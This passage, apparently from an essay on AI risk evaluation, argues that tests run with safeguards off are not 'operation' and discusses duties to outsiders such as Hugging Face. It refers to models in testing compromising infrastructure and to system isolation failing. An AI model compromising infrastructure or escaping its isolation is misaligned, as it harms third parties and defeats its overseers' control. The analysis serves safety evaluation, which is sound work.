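Calling these tests "operation" could also lead an analyst to underestimate the danger. People normally use a released model with its safeguards on, but the companies deliberately ran these evaluations with some safeguards off. In a test that OpenAI designed after the incident, adding the instructions and surrounding software from its public product could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. A good safety record for the released product would therefore be weak evidence that the same model is safe under test.

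The objection is right about what developers owe to outsiders. Participants in a clinical trial can refuse to take part, and a rocket company has to count the people under its flight path, but Hugging Face had neither protection. For each test, a developer can record whether anyone has accepted the system for use, which helps an investigator date the faults. How much protection outsiders get should instead depend on what the system could reach if its isolation failed, which the developer can record separately.
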